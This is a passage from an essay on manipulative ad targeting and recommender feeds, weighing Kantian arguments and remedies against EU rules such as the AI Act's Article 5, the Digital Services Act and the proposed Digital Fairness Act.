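*Transparency as Manipulation?* (Wang, 2022) argues that disclosing how an algorithm works can discipline people as well as inform them. For example, if a lender publishes what raises a credit score, its customers may start arranging their lives around the score. *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (Klenk, 2023) agrees that transparency can be manipulative but rejects the "vulnerability view", which holds that the disclosure manipulates people by exploiting a weakness. Klenk prefers the "indifference view", his new name for his account of manipulation as careless influence. He explains in *Rethinking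 Manipulation* that "carelessness" made people think of lazy manipulators, when many manipulators plan with great care.

On the indifference view, a company manipulates people through a disclosure if it chooses the disclosure for its effect on them, without caring whether the disclosure reveals any reasons to them. Suppose the platform tests two true explanations under the skin-cream ad, both linked to the same full account of how the system works. When the line reads "Chosen partly because you deleted photos tonight", 40% of users can later say why they saw the ad, and 0.7% buy the cream. When it reads "Picked for you from your activity", 5% can say why, and 0.9% buy. If the platform keeps the second line because it sells more, it is using transparency to manipulate, and a critic can say so without showing that the line exploits a weakness.

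This is a reason to check how companies write their disclosures, but it doesn't justify withholding information from users. An assessor can ask for the test results and find out which figure the company used to choose the wording. A regulator could require the company to keep whichever version more users understand.

Ulrik Franke objects that arguments like Klenk's share the dangers of "positive liberty", the idea that people are free only when they act on the right reasons, because someone must then decide which reasons are right. Klenk replies that this worry may overgeneralise. A comprehension rule largely avoids the problem anyway, since it requires only that users know why they saw the ad and lets them decide what to make of that.

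### Opt-in personalisation

The woman also has no chance to refuse the timing of the low-mood ad. Opt-in personalisation corrects this by leaving mood-based ads off until she switches them on. Suppose that 12 users in 100 would switch the ads on if they were off, and 2 in 100 would switch them off if they were on. The other 86 would keep whichever default the company chose, so under an opt-out they would get mood-based ads because the company took their silence as agreement.

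The remedy fails if one switch covers too much. A runner may be glad to see ads based on his searches for shoes, but if the only setting is "personalised ads", he also has to accept ads based on his moods. The remedy also fails if the company asks again every evening until he is tired enough to agree. The company should offer a separate switch for moods and remember a refusal. But it can't offer one for every inference, because people who face forty switches will click through them all without reading.

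### Barring inferences about mood

A company can instead bar its systems from choosing ads based on users' moods and other weaknesses. This stops the exploitation itself without requiring users to do anything.

Deleting a category called "feels unattractive" would achieve little, because a model can identify the same evenings from the hour and the photographs the user deletes. The platform has to limit how the model uses those signals. In the earlier auction, the estimated chance that the user would buy the cream rose from 0.4% to 0.9% on her bad evening. If the platform used the ordinary figure of 0.4% every evening, the cream ad's expected value would stay at 3.2 cents, and the shoe ad would win with 5 cents. This works only if the platform excludes the bad evenings when it calculates the ordinary figure.

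A complete ban on inferring when people are vulnerable would also prevent some good uses. A gambling helpline could no longer reach a man while he was losing money, and a platform could no longer estimate which evenings are bad for a woman so that it can stop showing her beauty ads then. The company could instead ban the inference for selling and allow it for help that the person would want just as much with a clear head. Someone would then have to police the exception, because a clinic that charges €3,000 for a course of therapy would have a commercial reason to present itself as a helpline.

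### Ranking by what users say they want

The late-night feed treats whatever holds the man's attention as what he wants. Ranking videos by what users say they want corrects this. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that the European Commission, the EU's executive, wants TikTok to base recommendations on users' explicit wishes instead of signals such as viewing time. According to the Commission, tapping "not interested" on TikTok stops working after a while, and refreshing the feed helps only briefly.

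A company can also collect users' wishes, give them hardly any weight, and still truthfully announce that it takes them into account. In the earlier example, a weight of −100 on the man's likely requests for fewer videos of a given kind was just enough to put the calm video first after midnight. With a weight of −10, the distressing video scores 65 − 3 = 62 and the calm one 40 − 0.2 = 39.8, so the distressing video is ranked first.

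An assessor should therefore measure what people are shown after they ask for a change. Suppose a man presses a button to see fewer distressing videos, and their share of his feed falls from 30% to 5% that day. If it is back at 25% two weeks later, the button doesn't do what he wanted.

### Easy exit

Some products keep users by making it tedious to stop. The remedy is to make stopping easy, whether a user wants to close her account or only wants the feed to end at midnight.

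People may not use an option to leave a platform, even when leaving would be good for them. Aylsworth and Castro describe a 2018 experiment in which economists offered Facebook users money to quit for four weeks. The average price was about $180, yet most users reported feeling happier without Facebook, and they used it much less afterwards. Many of them had apparently overestimated what they would miss, and an exit button doesn't correct that mistake. A trial break might, because people could find out how much they actually miss the platform.

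A company also can't answer every complaint by saying that users are free to leave. That wouldn't excuse a restaurant that pads its bills. A woman who wants to see her friends' photographs shouldn't have to give them up to avoid ads based on her mood.

### What technology companies owe their users

Most of these remedies cost money, so a company may ask why it should adopt them before a law requires it to. Aylsworth and Castro begin their answer with the duty each of us has to protect our own humanity, the ability to set and pursue our own ends, because it matters morally. They conclude that we should be "digital minimalists", people who use technology intentionally and in ways that don't conflict with this ability.

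Since other people's humanity matters too, we also have a duty to promote digital minimalism in them. Aylsworth and Castro derive this duty for parents, teachers and close friends from the command to treat people always as ends. They derive it for employers, and for those who develop and deploy technology, from the ban on treating people merely as means. The difference is important because Kant leaves us some latitude in how far we promote other people's ends, but none to use people merely as means. A friend may therefore decide how much to help you with your screen time, but a company that exploits your exhaustion to keep you watching can't defend this by saying it has done enough for you elsewhere.

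Aylsworth and Castro also extend the argument to group agents, with the body politic as their main example. A people facing a pandemic or climate change has to act together, so it needs to govern itself in something like the way a person does. They argue that the attention economy, in which companies compete for people's attention, undermines trust and thereby democratic legitimacy. Groups' obligations therefore rest on the value of autonomy, as individuals' do.

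This applies to a video company only if the company is enough like an agent to have duties. It can adopt watch time as a goal, compare it with other goals and drop it, which is roughly what Kant means by setting an end. No single engineer can change what the feed rewards, so if the duty fell only on individuals, each could truthfully say that the change was beyond her power. This counts against the sceptic's view that only the managers have wills and so only they can have duties. If the company has the duty, its directors must give somebody the authority to carry it out. Having a duty doesn't imply that the company has a dignity of its own that users must respect.

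Kant separates duties of virtue, which concern the ends we adopt, from duties of right, which concern outward conduct. The state may enforce only duties of right. Aylsworth and Castro argue that protecting other people's autonomy is both a duty of virtue and a duty of right, and a legislator needs the argument from right. A consent switch that exists only because the law requires it still fails Kleingeld's test, but the woman can use it.

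### The AI Act's threshold of significant harm

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI and has applied since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation and sets four conditions.

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
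3. Someone therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her, to another person or to a group.

The first three conditions describe an interference with autonomy, but the ban applies only if the fourth is also met. Article 5(1)(b), which covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, also requires significant harm to a person. So both rules prevent harm, and interfering with someone's autonomy doesn't by itself break either of them.

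The Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, from February 2025, help with the late-night feed, because they state that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. They help less with the low-mood ad, because they exclude loneliness from the vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b), on the grounds that anyone can be lonely and it isn't a specific social or economic situation. The same reasoning seems to exclude feeling unattractive. They add that exploiting such states might still fall under Article 5(1)(a), but a regulator would then have to prove significant harm.

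Each woman who buys the cream through the low-mood ad pays €20 for something she values at €14, so she loses €6. Suppose a clinic times an ad in the same way and sells a €6,000 treatment that its buyers value at €4,200, so each loses €1,800. Article 5(1)(a), which requires significant harm, could well cover the clinic's ad, but it would be hard to call €6 a significant harm. In both cases, the platform estimated when a woman would decide badly and chose that moment to sell to her. A Kantian thinks the platform wronged both women, but can accept that the one who lost €1,800 has the more serious complaint.

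A lawyer could try to argue from the buyers' combined losses. The 20,000 buyers of the cream lose €120,000 between them, Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to groups, and the guidelines treat the scale of a harm as relevant. But even if this argument succeeded, the woman's protection would depend on how many other people had bought the cream.

The threshold can reasonably be defended because breaches of Article 5 carry the heaviest fines in the AI Act, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and a legislator may want to reserve those for serious harm. A different law would then need to cover small exploitative sales.

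### Rules in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, contains several rules that apply without proof of harm. Article 25 protects autonomy directly by forbidding platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. However, the low-mood ad can appear in an ordinary interface. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) also notes that Article 25 excludes practices already covered by EU consumer law or data protection law.

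Article 26(3) bans ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation. Article 28(2) bans profiling-based ads to users whom the platform knows with reasonable certainty to be minors. These rules protect people's control over intimate facts and protect children because their judgement is immature, so they are closer to protecting autonomy than to preventing harm. They would protect a 14-year-old from the low-mood ad if the platform knew her age. They probably wouldn't protect a 30-year-old woman, because a bad evening is not obviously a fact about her health.

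Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. This protects autonomy by giving users a choice, and a feed without profiling can't be tailored to an individual's habits, such as late-night use. But users have to find the option, and those who choose it also lose the personalised recommendations they like.

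Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their systems create, including risks to mental health and to fundamental rights such as human dignity. These articles could therefore support a Kantian complaint, but the European Commission's case against TikTok has concentrated on harm. In November 2026, the Commission objected in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image can damage users' mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults. According to Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026), the Commission had already issued preliminary findings about TikTok's addictive design in February and its protection of minors in July.

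In the November case, as in the late-night feed, nobody needs to have chosen the sequence of videos. According to Martin, investigators deliberately examined videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, because the problem was repetition. They analysed about 20,000 videos and obtained internal documents, and one official said they had enough information without the exact algorithm. That is encouraging for other regulators. The findings are not final, and TikTok can contest them before the Commission decides whether to fine it up to 6% of its annual global revenue.

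The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concludes that the DSA has not yet made it clearer whether the measures large platforms take against harm from their advertising systems are effective.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate it, so as of December 2026 it is not yet binding. A separate reform in the same package would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases (Benton, 2026, *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*).

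Article 10 would forbid any trader, not just a platform, to run an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would protect autonomy without requiring a minimum level of harm. The proposal also blacklists ten manipulative designs, such as fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the list. She thinks existing law often prohibits such designs, but that they have spread because regulators had to make complex legal assessments to establish that they were unfair.

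Article 12 would extend the DSA's limits on profiling-based ads, which protect minors and sensitive data, to traders who are not platforms. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment also included a broader ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, which Article 12 omits. For a Kantian this is the most serious omission in the proposal, because the ban would have come closest to prohibiting the low-mood ad. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that a Commission official told journalists personalised advertising to adults remains a "lawful business model". Article 13, on personalised prices for minors and vulnerable consumers, aims to prevent harm, since it applies only where the pricing is reasonably likely to cause it.

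A critic of the low-mood ad might have a stronger case under the proposal's general ban on unfair practices. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the proposal's recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. But the circumstance must be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", and one bad evening may not qualify. The platform's own tests could be the best evidence that it does, if they showed that women bought the cream on such evenings but didn't want it when thinking clearly.

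The proposal would also cover feeds on which nobody buys anything, because it counts continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks (counts of consecutive days of use). Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that this proposal and the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The KIDS Act would ban such features for children. For adults, Article 17 mainly requires an off switch, which protects autonomy but leaves users to turn the features off themselves.

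Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, defended the difference by saying that many adults like these features, for instance streaks for exercise or learning a language. That is a good reason to permit streaks but a poor reason to turn them on for everybody, since the people who like them could turn them on themselves. The Commission considered turning such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal replies that 58% of the consultation's respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. People who answer consultations aren't typical users, so the figure is weak evidence of what the public wants. The stronger argument for an opt-in is that someone who can't stop watching at one in the morning will find it hard to go looking for the setting that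 turns these features off.

Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens in Parliament, fears that Article 17 will produce another "stupid cookie banner", with users choosing which addictive features to accept each time they open a site or an app. An opt-in could produce the same banner unless the law also limited how often companies could ask.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The best-known American case on platform design was based on injury. A young woman sued Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, alleging that their platforms had addicted her in childhood, and a Los Angeles jury held the companies responsible for damage to her mental health. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict. Meta appealed in July 2026, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social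 media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's appeal a few days later.

Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that the jury found Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. A Kantian would recognise this complaint, which is close to Baron's combination of intent and recklessness. But the court held the companies liable for the damage to the woman's health. Another girl who was hooked by the same design, but whose health didn't suffer, would have much less to sue for, although the companies had treated her the same way. The verdict is also a weak precedent, since a jury's decision doesn't bind other courts and the appeals could reverse it.

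### A legal right not to be manipulated

Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, is wary of turning the moral right not to be manipulated into a general legal one because he sees serious risks of vagueness and overbreadth. Under a vague law, a cosmetics company couldn't tell in advance whether the slogan "Feel like yourself again" was illegal, and an overbroad law might ban graphic health warnings. Sunstein would therefore start with particular practices he regards as theft, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time.

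Vagueness is a good reason to prohibit particular practices, but it doesn't support a threshold of significant harm. The law against theft has no such threshold, so a pickpocket who takes €6 is still guilty. The comparison with the low-mood ad is imperfect, because the woman hands over her money herself and gets a cream in return. Still, if the platform got the sale by exploiting her poor judgement, a legislator who accepts Sunstein's analogy shouldn't dismiss her complaint just because the sum is small.

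A rule for this case could avoid the word "manipulation". It might forbid companies from using estimates of a consumer's low mood, or signals that stand in for such estimates, to time advertisements unless she has switched this on. A company could check its compliance by testing whether its system still chose the same ads when those signals changed. The rule would restrict some harmless ads, such as one for a comedy club, but the club could still advertise to people who had agreed or who had searched for a night out.

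Companies could respond to such a narrow rule by targeting exhaustion or loneliness instead, and the legislator would have to keep amending it. The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission extend the blacklist of manipulative designs without a new law, but ad timing is hardly an interface feature. Sibony and colleagues would let the Commission update the whole blacklist, which might allow it to add a rule about timing. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, even the narrower power will probably be disputed, because EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for Parliament and the member states.
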